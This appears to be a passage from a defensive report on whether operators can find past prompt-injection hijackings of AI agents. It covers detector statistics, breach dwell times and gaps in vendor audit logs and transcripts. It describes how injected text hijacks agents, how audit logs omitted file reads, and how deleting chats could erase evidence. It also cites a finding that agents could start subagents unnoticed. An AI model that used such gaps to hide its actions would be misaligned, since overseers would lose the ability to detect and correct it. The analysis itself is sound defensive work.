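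Tired reviewers reduce the sensitivity of the whole search. If they dismiss half of the true alerts along with the false ones, sensitivity falls from 60% to 30%. An operator can put a slower, more careful check between the detector and the staff. If this check removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, staff have about 100 false alerts to read, and sensitivity falls only to 54%. A large search would hardly be practical without such a check, because even with a 1% false-positive rate, a single pass over the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would have produced almost five million false alerts.

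A detector can produce trustworthy alerts and still miss many attacks. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, a baby who tests positive certainly has the disorder. A false-positive rate of one in 13,000 cuts that probability to 4.9%. If the test also misses 10% of affected babies instead of none, the probability only falls to 4.5%. A security team that wants its alerts to be worth reading therefore has good reason to reduce false positives, even if its detector then misses more attacks. But anyone relying on a search that finds nothing needs to know how many attacks the detector misses.

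Rarity can also make a poor detector look excellent. In the example of five compromised runs in a million, the detector misses two, so a run without an alert has a 99.9998% chance of being clean. With the detector switched off, the chance would be 99.9995%. Axelsson's equations also show that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. Customers therefore learn almost nothing about a company's search when it quotes such a percentage.

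### When misses come together, and when records change

So far, the review has had an independent chance of recognising each compromised run. If that chance is 60% and an attacker compromises ten runs, the review will miss all ten only about once in 10,000 times. Real attacks are unlikely to work like that, because an attacker who finds an email text that hijacks the agent will probably reuse it, and a review that can't recognise the text in one run won't recognise it in the other nine. A sensitivity of 60% may mean that the review always recognises six techniques out of ten and never recognises the other four, in which case the chance of missing all ten runs is 40%.

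The rule of three fails here too because it requires independent trials, as Winkler and colleagues state. If there is a 40% chance that the review cannot detect the technique, reading more runs won't bring the chance of a false all-clear below 40%. Axelsson describes tests for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates "fell sharply" on attacks that were new to the detectors. Okta's investigators searched for the wrong type of log entry, so they would have missed the downloads however many there were.

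Repeating the same search adds little if it can't recognise the attack. Repetition helps more when each search has an independent chance of finding the compromise, but a new compromise can begin between searches. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, which examines how well Australia would detect polio, finds that a run of negative results raises confidence that the country is free of polio only up to a ceiling, which depends on the risk of new introductions and the sensitivity of the surveillance. Suppose a lasting compromise, such as a false entry in an agent's memory, has a 2% chance of starting each month, and each monthly search has a 33.6% chance of finding it. If every search finds nothing, the probability of a compromise settles at about 4% instead of falling towards zero.

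The calculation assumes that coverage is the same whether or not a compromise happened. That assumption fails if an attacker can delete the traces, because coverage may then be complete for every harmless run and zero for the compromised one. If half of all attackers could do this to the operator with the thorough search, the search would find 47% of compromises instead of 93%, and an empty result would leave a 5.6% probability of compromise instead of 0.8%. If every attacker could do it, an empty result would not lower the probability at all. The Drift victims avoided this problem only because the thieves couldn't delete Salesforce's event logs.

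### What to do when nobody knows the numbers

An operator can usually work out *t* from its retention settings and estimate *c* from its logging, but it rarely knows *p* or *d* and has to guess them, so the formula's result is also a guess. Axelsson concedes that the probabilities in the intrusion example are subjective. Green points out in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* that researchers planning a survey to find out how common a disease is first need some idea of how common it is. The starting assumption can also change the answer a great deal. Winkler and colleagues show that if doctors assume the new contrast agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the upper limit on its risk falls from 1.8% to 0.11%.

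The operator can let its readers choose *p*, the probability of a compromise before the search. Whatever value they choose, an empty search multiplies the odds of a compromise by 1 − *ctd*. If a company publishes its *ctd*, each customer can calculate the probability after the search, as here for the two searches described earlier.

| Probability before the search | After the weaker search (*ctd* = 0.336) | After the thorough search (*ctd* = 0.931) |
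|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 6.5% |

If a customer initially thinks a compromise is as likely as not, finding nothing in the weaker search offers little reassurance, but finding nothing in the thorough search lowers the probability to 6.5%.

The operator can measure *d* by having someone plant compromised runs among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers recognise. Researchers test intrusion detectors in a similar way, and Axelsson describes studies in which they inserted attacks into normal traffic. A small test gives only a rough estimate. By the rule of three, reviewers who recognise all of 30 planted runs could still be missing up to 10% of such runs. If they recognise 18 of the 30, their sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. Green accounts for this uncertainty by giving sensitivity a range of likely values,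 which will probably increase the number of samples a survey needs. Planted runs also test only the techniques their creators thought of, so the measured sensitivity is likely to be too high for an inventive attacker.

Animal-health authorities have worked with these limits for decades and have adjusted what they claim. Stevenson and Sergeant point out that only a perfect test of every animal at risk could demonstrate freedom from disease. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* records that in 2013 the European Union replaced the status "free" of classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, with "negligible risk". *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, on another sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, excludes unsampled areas from its calculations and states that the results hold only for the rest. An operator's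 bounded claim follows the same principle, and readers could judge how much weight to give it if it also included the measured sensitivity of the review.

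## How long ordinary breaches go unnoticed

How far back an operator's records must go to reveal a compromise depends on how long compromises usually go unnoticed. Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, has published figures on this for ordinary break-ins since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a system before someone detects them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

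Most logs would cover two weeks, but half of the intrusions lasted longer. Of all the intrusions, 41.5% were noticed within a week, while 38.3% went unnoticed for more than a month, 11.6% for more than six months, and 6% for more than a year.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, after a median of 9 days. In 34%, an outsider such as the police or a security company alerted the victim, after a median of 25 days. In the remaining 14%, the attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom note, after a median of 7 days. Outsiders report the intrusions that victims have missed, which are probably harder to spot, so their longer median doesn't show that they are slow.

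Espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime, and several of those went undetected for more than a year. Mandiant describes intruders who use tools already on the victim's systems, remove their traces and imitate legitimate products. The North Korean workers have less to disguise, because their employers gave them their accounts.

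### When an intrusion outlasts the log

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a system. Mandiant links it to a suspected Chinese espionage group, and the intrusions in which it appeared lasted 393 days on average before detection. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. In an average case, this would happen:

1. On day 1 the intruder breaks in, and a log records the connection.
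2. About 90 days later, the system deletes that record.
3. On day 393 someone notices the intrusion. The oldest surviving record dates from about day 303.
4. Investigators can see the last three months of activity. By then the intruder is using valid passwords, so even these records look much like an administrator's ordinary work.

The missing ten months include the break-in, so the victim can't tell which flaw or password let the intruder in, or be confident that the route is closed. Thefts may also have happened in those months, and Mandiant warns that organisations without the records to measure a theft may have to assume the worst. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, but that would still miss the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, as would the one-year minimum Mandiant recommends for records of administrators' actions.

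The same problem affects espionage more generally. If the median time to detection is 122 days, more than half of intrusions began before the earliest records in a 90-day log. When an intruder is detected after 122 days, the log is missing the first 32.

The table uses Mandiant's breakdown of dwell times to show, for other retention periods, how often the log would no longer include the first day of an intrusion by the day of detection. It separates ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, from all other intrusions.

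| Log kept for | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| 30 days | 38% | 22% | 41% |
| 6 months | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| 1 year | 6% | 0% | 7% |

For ordinary intrusions, the 30-day default that Anthropic once used would have been too short in more than a third of cases.

These percentages are based on the optimistic assumption that the log survives intact until its normal expiry date. Mandiant saw attackers remove traces in about a quarter of its investigations. In one ransomware attack, the attackers encrypted the network logs along with the servers, which made it much harder to work out whether they had also stolen data. Logs also keep expiring during an investigation unless someone stops the deletion.

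A search for a compromise that starts from the date of a fix can miss earlier attacks. Google's analysts estimate that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the vendor released a patch. Many customers also stay exposed long after the release. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

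### Devices that leave little to examine

On laptops and servers, security teams rely heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and raises alerts. Even there, Mandiant reports that organisations often keep the alerts for 180 days or more but keep the detailed activity data for only 7 to 30 days.

Many other devices can't run this software. They include routers, remote-access gateways, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. Manufacturers give network devices a minimal operating system to leave more computing power for their main job. The devices' storage typically holds only settings and necessary programs. Records of administrators' activity are among the best evidence of misuse, but if a device keeps them at all, they usually stay on that device.

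Attackers take advantage of this. Some run malware only in memory, where a restart can erase it. Others don't need malware for the theft itself. One Chinese espionage group collected passwords with the traffic-recording function built into its victims' network equipment. The BRICKSTORM group copied virtual computers that held passwords and read the copies while they were switched off, so the security software inside them never raised an alert.

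Investigators who suspect that such a device was compromised may therefore find too little evidence to confirm that an attacker was on it, or that an attempt to exploit a flaw succeeded. If they find nothing, they have learned very little. The same is true of an operator that looks for an injection without transcripts.

### Why Verizon's and IBM's figures look different

IBM's figures look much worse than Mandiant's. Organisations in IBM's latest annual study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The total of 247 days was six days longer than in the previous study (ASIS International, *Threat Actors Embrace AI*, 2026).

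Much of the gap between IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 exists because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant reports a median. A few very long cases can raise a mean a great deal but hardly affect a median. Mandiant also publishes the share of its cases in each range of dwell times, such as one to six months. If every case fell in the middle of its range, Mandiant's mean would be about 115 days.

The two companies also use different cases and methods. Mandiant reports on intrusions its own staff investigated. IBM works with the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. Their latest study surveyed 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

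Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Its latest report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". If a victim has no record of what left its systems, the event may count as an incident but won't count as a breach.

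How researchers collect cases can greatly affect their results. Ransomware accounts for 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Part of the difference is probably that Verizon gathers data in bulk on public extortion campaigns and the activity of ransomware groups, and attacks that criminals publicise are easy to count.

The reports also differ in what they count as an AI breach. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware that uses AI. Both can be right. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to talk a help desk into resetting a password, IBM can count the breach as AI-enabled while Mandiant attributes it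 to human failure.

The victim's own AI system is not the target in either case. Separately, more than 20% of organisations in an IBM study reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a security incident, so the share among companies in general may differ. The category is also much wider than hijacked agents. There is little earlier data for comparison, since IBM first studied security incidents involving AI in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

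"Shadow AI", the use of AI services that an employer hasn't approved, was the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data on leaks from company devices. An employee who pastes source code into a private chatbot account may expose the code, but no attacker has taken control of anything. Shadow AI can still delay the discovery of a breach. According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, IBM's 2025 study found that incidents involving shadow AI cost more, probably because they take longer to detect and contain than those involving approved tools.

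Mandiant describes one attack in which intruders used a victim's own AI tool. Malware called QUIETVAULT checked infected computers for AI command-line tools and, if it found one, gave it a prepared prompt to search for configuration files. The malware then tried to collect access tokens for software projects and copy them to a public page. Because the malware was already on the computer before it used the AI tool, it would have left ordinary traces there in addition to anything the tool recorded.

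All this evidence is also getting old. Verizon (2026) points out that its data predate the latest frontier models, and Mandiant's figures end in December 2025. Neither report can show how often attackers hijacked agents in 2026.

### What breach statistics leave out

All three reports leave out breaches that were still undiscovered when the researchers finished collecting data, because a breach has no measured dwell time until someone discovers it. Intruders therefore go undetected for longer than the published figures suggest, but nobody can tell from those figures how much longer.

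Mandiant's clients are also not a random sample of organisations, because they had to know or suspect that something was wrong and then hire a specialist firm. The median can change from year to year because the mix of attackers or clients changes. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024, and Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's announcement of the report (Kutscher, 2026), suggests that attackers are also getting better at evading defences. The median alone can't separate these explanations.

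The median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, then rose again. Some of the fall may reflect a change in the attacks rather than better detection. Ransomware attackers end their own dwell time by demanding money, and in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025 the victim learned of the breach from the attackers. If such attacks become more common or move faster, the median falls even if defenders get no better at detecting breaches.

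Ransomware doesn't explain most of the quick discoveries in 2025, however. It made up only 13% of cases, and 40.5% of the other intrusions were discovered within a week, almost the same share as for all cases. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months also fell, from 32% in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025. Victims now find 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 6% in 2011. Companies have probably become better at noticing the kinds of intrusion that eventually come to light.

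### Which patterns carry over to agents

Ordinary attackers often use genuine credentials, as a hijacked agent does. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Mandiant describes several groups that stole the tokens one online service uses to connect to another, as the Salesloft Drift thieves did. These tokens often remain valid after a user logs out, and a thief can use them without being asked for a second proof of identity.

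Stolen tokens still leave a clue if the thief connects from an unfamiliar machine, but an injected agent works from its usual place, under its usual account. This makes it more like the fake IT worker, whose employer authorised the account and who may do a good deal of genuine work. An operator deciding how long to keep transcripts would therefore do better to plan for the 122-day median than the 14-day one. Even 122 days is only a rough guide, because it doesn't come from data on agents. AI companies have reported delays in finding their own agents' unauthorised actions, but those figures can't be used instead, because no attacker was trying to hide the actions.

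Intruders can also steal data quietly through an AI agent. Someone who wants the furniture maker's price agreements has no reason to announce the theft, so the short dwell times of ransomware don't apply. Even specialists may be unable to tell whether an intruder took anything. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations and classes the rest as "no observed data theft", which could include thefts that left no trace.

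Outsiders may be less likely to discover a compromised agent than an ordinary breach. About a third of the victims in Mandiant's data learned of the intrusion from an outsider, who must have seen some sign of it. When an agent is compromised by prompt injection, the provider has the best chance of noticing from outside. If it keeps and searches its customers' inputs, it can see the same malicious text reaching many of them. It would find no such pattern if the attack were a single email to one furniture maker.

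Ordinary breaches and hijacked agent runs differ most in how long the attacker has to stay. Spies who remain in a network for a year keep creating new records, so a company that has lost the first ten months of records can still catch them in the eleventh. A hijacked run may be over in a minute. By Mandiant's definition, the attacker was hardly present, yet the victim could take a year to find out. Once the record of that run expires, there may be nothing left to find unless the attacker also stole a key or planted a false entry in the agent's memory.

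However, an agent's run can be much easier to reconstruct than a BRICKSTORM intrusion. Investigators of a network break-in have to piece together months of records from many devices. They could reconstruct the furniture maker's hijacked run from one transcript, if the operator or provider still had it.

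## What agent products record and what they leave out

Whether anyone can find the transcript of a hijacked run depends on which product and plan the operator uses, which settings it has turned on, and where the run took place. Some products give customers most of a transcript. Others give only a list of events, and outside tests have found entries missing from those lists.

### What a list of events can show

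Security engineers distinguish metadata from content. Metadata covers who did something, when, and which file or message it concerned. Content is the text of the user's prompt, the model's response and whatever the agent's tools returned.

Copilot's audit log contains only metadata. According to Microsoft, an entry lists the user, time, application and agent, and references the files, emails and sites that Copilot used for its answer. It includes only ID numbers for the prompt and response. *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a CIAOPS guide for administrators, points out that an entry shows that a conversation happened and which files it involved, but not the wording.

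If the furniture maker used Copilot, the entries for the hijacked run should list the supplier's email, the delivery schedule and the price agreements. They leave out the employee's request and the hidden paragraph in the email, so a reader who wondered why a question about delivery dates led Copilot to the price agreements couldn't rule out that the employee had asked for them. Each listed item also has a flag for whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in it. A positive flag is a strong lead, but a negative flag is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because an injection that worked has probably got past the detector.

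Microsoft deliberately left the text of prompts out of the Copilot log. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that prompts can contain confidential or personal information. If the log included them, any administrator with access to it could read that information, and an intruder who took over an administrator's account could collect all of it. The log also omits the subject lines and bodies of emails.

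Staff with special privileges can still retrieve prompts and responses through eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal and compliance investigations. Splunk warns that this takes several steps to set up. An operator can use the audit log to pick out suspicious runs and then retrieve the prompts and responses from only those runs. This works only if the log lists every file the agent read.

### Files that Copilot read without a record

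For at least a year, Copilot's audit log did not reliably record which files Copilot had opened. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, noticed the problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature that relied on the log. Korman reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had opened it. A user could also cause this deliberately, for any file, with a simple request. The log records Copilot's reading of a file as a Copilot entry and not as an ordinary file access, so when that entry was missing, no other entry showed that the file had been read.

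*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes the fault slightly more narrowly, as details missing from audit events for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. If that is right, the log might still show that a conversation took place. Searching the log for the file would find nothing under either description.

Korman reported the problem at once. Within a week Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still showed staff trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, because it would install the fix itself and customers would not need to do anything. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

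Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, found the flaw before Korman and disclosed it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* (2025). Microsoft therefore left it open for about a year after his public disclosure.

Microsoft's reason for silence makes sense for the fix, which customers didn't have to install, but less sense for the logs they already had. A hospital that relies on the audit log to show who opened patient files, or a company investigating an employee who left for a competitor, would need to know that the log might be incomplete. Korman, who found the fault by accident, thinks most organisations that used Copilot before the fix probably have gaps in their logs.

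A Copilot audit log from before 18 August 2025 can still show that Copilot read a file, but it can't show that Copilot didn't. Nobody can measure how much the log missed, because the missing entries left nothing to count. Deliberate omissions are a bigger problem than accidental ones, because an attacker could use them to hide the compromised run. Korman had a dishonest employee in mind, but an injected instruction could probably have kept a read out of the log too.

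EchoLeak's discovery in January 2025 and its final fix in May both fall within this period. If a customer searched the Copilot log for stolen files that summer and found none, that was little evidence that nothing had been stolen. Few customers could repeat the search today, because Copilot entries expire after 180 days by default, even on Microsoft's premium audit tier, according to Microsoft documentation cited in *Control 3.1*, a logging guide for financial firms. With that setting, the last of the unreliable entries expired in mid-February 2026.

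### Changes to agents that nobody could trace

A second outside test found gaps in records of changes to the agents themselves. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for companies that want to build their own agents, and Microsoft's documentation says that it logs administrators' actions by default. Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog built an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four documented kinds of event were missing:

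- changing how users log in to the agent, including removing the login altogether
- changing the agent's detailed logging, which can include its conversations
- sharing the agent with other people in the company
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation log, published the result and then questioned it from outside as an anonymous user. The audit log would have shown none of these changes. It would not have shown the questions either, because Microsoft records Copilot interactions only for logged-in users.

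Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft fixed all four by early October. When Datadog retested in November, two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft worked on a further fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog still found that the two events appeared only occasionally or not at all.

An operator can copy Datadog's method with little effort by doing each thing the log is supposed to record and checking that an entry appears. The test is worth repeating regularly, because a log that passed in October could not be trusted in November.

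### Settings that drop records unnoticed

Correct log entries may still not reach security teams, who usually search a central monitoring system that collects copies of logs from many products. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (Graslie, 2026), a reference sheet from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, shows how those copies go missing in Microsoft 365. Five sets of controls determine what reaches security teams, each with its own administration page, permissions and way of failing.

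Records from Copilot, Teams and Microsoft's Power Platform arrive through a subscription to a data feed named Audit.General. If the subscription lapses, the records stop arriving and no error message appears. Another common source, a table named OfficeActivity, contains by default only about 40% of the activity in Microsoft's main audit log, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing. An analyst who searches only that table can't reach a coverage above roughly 0.4.

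The same thing can happen with Microsoft's tools for tracking down intruders. One of the tables that analysts use to look for Copilot activity gets its data from a separate service, Defender for Cloud Apps. Microsoft warns that if the company has never deployed that service, queries fail or return no results. Someone unfamiliar with the setup could take an empty result to mean that there was no suspicious activity.

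Other records don't exist until an administrator turns on logging. Anthropic tells new business customers to do this before they give staff access, because activity from before logging starts can't be added later. Some products had no such log until recently. Google's main Gemini log for its office software starts on 20 June 2025. Google (2026) began rolling out audit logs for Gemini Notebook, which works with sources the user has collected, on 3 September 2026.

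### Four companies' records compared

The table compares what business customers could obtain in late 2026 from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The products it covers include Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Claude Cowork can read and write files, browse the web and run scheduled tasks. Anthropic also sells a coding agent, Claude Code.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out | How long it lasts by default | Who can read it | Plan or extra cost |
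|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | User, time, app, files and emails read, injection flag | Text of prompts, responses and tool results | 180 days | Staff with an audit-log role; the text needs further privileges | Included for Microsoft's own AI products; pay-as-you-go for other companies' |
| ChatGPT compliance logs | Chats; Codex prompts, responses and tool calls; custom agents' runs, memory access and calls to other services | Software that the customer builds on OpenAI's models | 30 days | Holders of an access key; only a workspace owner can grant access to chat messages | Enterprise or Edu plan |
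| Claude session transcripts, for Cowork and Claude Code | Prompts, responses, tool calls and the text of results | The model's reasoning, standing instructions, images and PDFs; Claude Code's cloud sessions | 6 years for sessions on users' machines; no set period for Cowork in the cloud | Holders of a compliance key | Enterprise plan, at no separate charge |
| Claude audit log | Sign-ins; changes to members, chats, projects and files | Titles and text of chats; Cowork activity | Exports reach back 180 days | Organisation owners | Enterprise plan |
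| Gemini log in Google Workspace | User, time, app and type of action | Text of prompts and responses | 180 days | Administrators with an audit privilege | Fuller search tool only in some editions |

Only the ChatGPT and Claude transcripts come close to what an investigator of the furniture maker's run would need. Elastic, whose software collects these logs, lists requests to connected apps and the responses among the events OpenAI provides. If the agent fetched the supplier's email through such a connection, the logs should therefore contain the hidden paragraph as well as the employee's request. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the logs are available for 30 days, and customers who want to keep them longer should download them continuously. A company that doesn't do so, and discovers a theft after 122 days, the median for espionage in ordinary networks, will have lost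 the logs of the theft about three months earlier.

Anthropic's transcripts last much longer but omit some content, as Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains. By default, the system cuts off each piece of text from a tool after 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 English words. An instruction hidden near the end of a long document would not appear unless the investigator asked for the longer version, which allows about a hundred times as much text. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders, so the investigator would need the original file to find an injection in one. The transcripts also omit the operator's standing instructions, but the operator should have its own copy.

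Google's log gives the least detail about any one request. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, each entry records an action from a fixed list, such as "summarize_file", and the app in which it happened. Administrators can find more detail in other logs. Since 2024, the Google Drive log has had an entry for each file Gemini reads to answer a request (Google, 2024). A later Google notice, reposted by Devicebase, describes a similar entry for Gmail messages. The furniture maker could match users and times across the three logs to establish that Gemini opened the supplier's email and then the price agreements. As with Copilot, these entries wouldn't show who wanted Gemini to do this.

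Companies that build their own agents on a provider's models get fewer records from the provider. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says these customers can get a record of administrators' actions, but no prompts or responses. OpenAI's compliance logs don't cover such agents, according to the security firm Enkrypt AI. These companies run the code that assembles the model's input, so they can keep full transcripts, but the transcripts will exist only if the companies have saved them themselves.

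### Whether Anthropic's logs still exclude Cowork

An archived page from March 2026 shows that Anthropic did not capture Cowork activity in its audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which customers' software can use to fetch records. Anthropic advised customers who needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

In August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that customers could now retrieve full transcripts of sessions in both products, and said that this "closes a gap". The events that Anthropic lists for the audit log cover sign-ins, chats, projects and files, but still include none for Cowork. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells monitoring for such products, reached the same conclusion about the log in September. An investigator who exports only the audit log could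 therefore wrongly conclude that nobody had used Cowork.

The new transcripts don't cover sessions that ended before capture began. If someone hijacked a Cowork session in spring 2026, the main evidence would be any conversation history still on the employee's computer and whatever the operator had collected by other means.

Smaller customers may still have no central record. Anthropic sells them a Team plan, on which Cowork and the option to run it in the cloud are both on by default, according to Anthropic. The audit log and the Compliance API's transcripts require the more expensive Enterprise plan. Team customers can have Cowork send events to their own monitoring systems, but Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that no data is sent until an administrator sets this up.

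In current versions, the stream also leaves out prompts, responses and the details of tool calls unless the company turns them on. Even with everything on, Cowork's stream reports only facts about a tool's result, such as its size and whether the call succeeded. It would show the agent's search for the price agreements but not the email that led to it. Unlike many audit logs, the stream puts a shared label on all the events that follow from one prompt. An investigator can use the label to list everything the agent did in response to that prompt, including which actions the user approved and which went ahead automatically.

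### Agents on personal machines

Many coding agents, and Cowork when it runs locally, work directly on an employee's computer. Anthropic builds the transcripts of these sessions from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the machine. The transcripts therefore contain the instructions Claude received and its output, but no independent record of what happened on the computer. Suppose an agent runs a script that copies a folder to an outside address. The transcript includes the command and any text from the script that the agent sent back to the model. If the script printed nothing, the transcript doesn't show which files it copied.

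Endpoint security software could fill this gap, but local Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. Anthropic now lets companies run their security software inside the virtual machine too, as a beta feature on macOS and Windows.

Some local agents leave the operator no transcript. Anthropic captures sessions only while users are signed in with their employer's Enterprise account. If an employee switches to a personal account on the same laptop, the agent can read the same files, but the employer receives no transcript. Enterprise customers can block personal accounts on their own network, though Harmonic Security notes that Team customers can't. The employer also receives no transcript of Claude Code sessions if the developer signs in with a separate developer key or uses Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon's. An operator that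 searches every transcript it can retrieve may therefore miss some of its agents' activity, and it can't determine from the transcripts how much it missed.

AI developers can also miss what their own agents do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading developers could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge.

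### Agents that start other agents

An agent may hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that it starts. Other agents start on a schedule, with no user present. In both cases, the product may record the work separately from the request that led to it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of its research app, Claude Science, can show the main agent's delegated work as separate sessions. In older versions, some of the app's background work appears as extra messages in the main transcript. The documentation also says that a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud belongs to an agent rather than a person, so filtering cloud sessions by user leaves it out. Each run of the task is a separate session, and no field contains the task's name.

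Suppose the furniture maker's employee has scheduled Cowork to answer supplier emails every night. An investigator who searches for cloud sessions under the employee's name will find none of those runs. Another field usually identifies the person who started the agent, but the investigator has to know to retrieve the whole organisation's sessions and then check that field.

### Actions on the provider's servers

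When an agent runs in the cloud, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, its traffic never crosses the operator's network. The same is true of some steps in local sessions. Cowork's tool for fetching web pages, for example, runs on Anthropic's servers, and a company's limits on Cowork's network access don't apply to it.

The provider's record of these actions may be the only one, so it matters who can delete it. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for a fixed period, and users can't delete them early through the Compliance API. But if Claude starts a cloud session from a chat, the session's transcript disappears when someone deletes the chat, and the operator can't recover it through the Compliance API. When Claude works in the messaging service Slack, Anthropic deletes the transcripts if someone deletes the channel. An attacker who controls an employee's account might be able to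 remove evidence by deleting the chat or channel, unless the operator has already exported a copy.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider normally doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering, so it has less text to leak. Anthropic warns that its transcripts contain passwords and personal data exactly as users and tools sent them, which makes stored transcripts worth stealing.

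The provider also can't search that text for past attacks. If it scans its stored transcripts after a flaw becomes public and reports finding no exploitation, the result doesn't cover customers with these contracts. Attackers may most want to reach these customers, since companies with valuable secrets have the most reason to ask for such terms.

The customer's own search can also mislead. When an investigator requests a local session covered by zero data retention, Anthropic's system returns "not found", and the list of sessions omits it too. The system also returns "not found" if the session never existed, its records have expired, or it belongs to an organisation that the investigator's key doesn't cover.

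However, the provider may have records that the customer can't see. Anthropic marks some messages in its transcripts as "not captured", and says this can also mean that it has a record but its data policies prevent it from releasing the text. A customer who finds this label should ask Anthropic before concluding that the evidence is gone.

An operator with a zero data retention contract can still keep its own transcripts. It could encrypt them, restrict who may read them and decide when to delete them. Keeping transcripts would restore some of the risk that the contract removed, but without them the operator may have no way to find out later what its agent read before sending the price agreements.

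## Experiments on recognising a hijacked run from its records

Even a complete transcript helps only if a reviewer can tell from it that someone hijacked the agent. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, software could usually trace a harmful action back to the text that caused it, once someone had pointed out the action. The published results are much weaker for finding hijacked runs among many transcripts when no one has pointed out a harmful action. An operator has to do this before it can say that it found no exploitation.

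### Searching without a lead

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) assembled 12,536 artificial transcripts of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Llama 3.3, an open language model, wrote them all. An injection succeeds in 5,536 of the transcripts, and the agent resists it in 1,500. Another 1,500 contain harmless text that resembles an attack, such as an email that mentions forwarding a document to the company's own audit address.

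The authors then trained a simple statistical classifier on surface features of the transcripts. It found 55.4% of the successful attacks, but its success depended heavily on how the agent behaved after the injection:

- It found 88.0% of attacks in which the agent worked for the attacker from then on.
- It found 23.1% of attacks in which the agent carried on with its task and took a single harmful step along the way.
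- It found 8.2% of attacks in which the agent took one or two harmful steps and then recovered.

The furniture maker's hijacked run, with one extra search and message, is most like the attacks the classifier missed. An operator that tested its review only on complete takeovers might estimate that it catches about 90% of attacks, when it catches closer to 10% of attacks like this one. The reported scores also imply that the classifier flagged about one in eight transcripts without a successful attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a weak detector to check that their benchmark could not be solved from surface clues alone, so better detectors should find more attacks.

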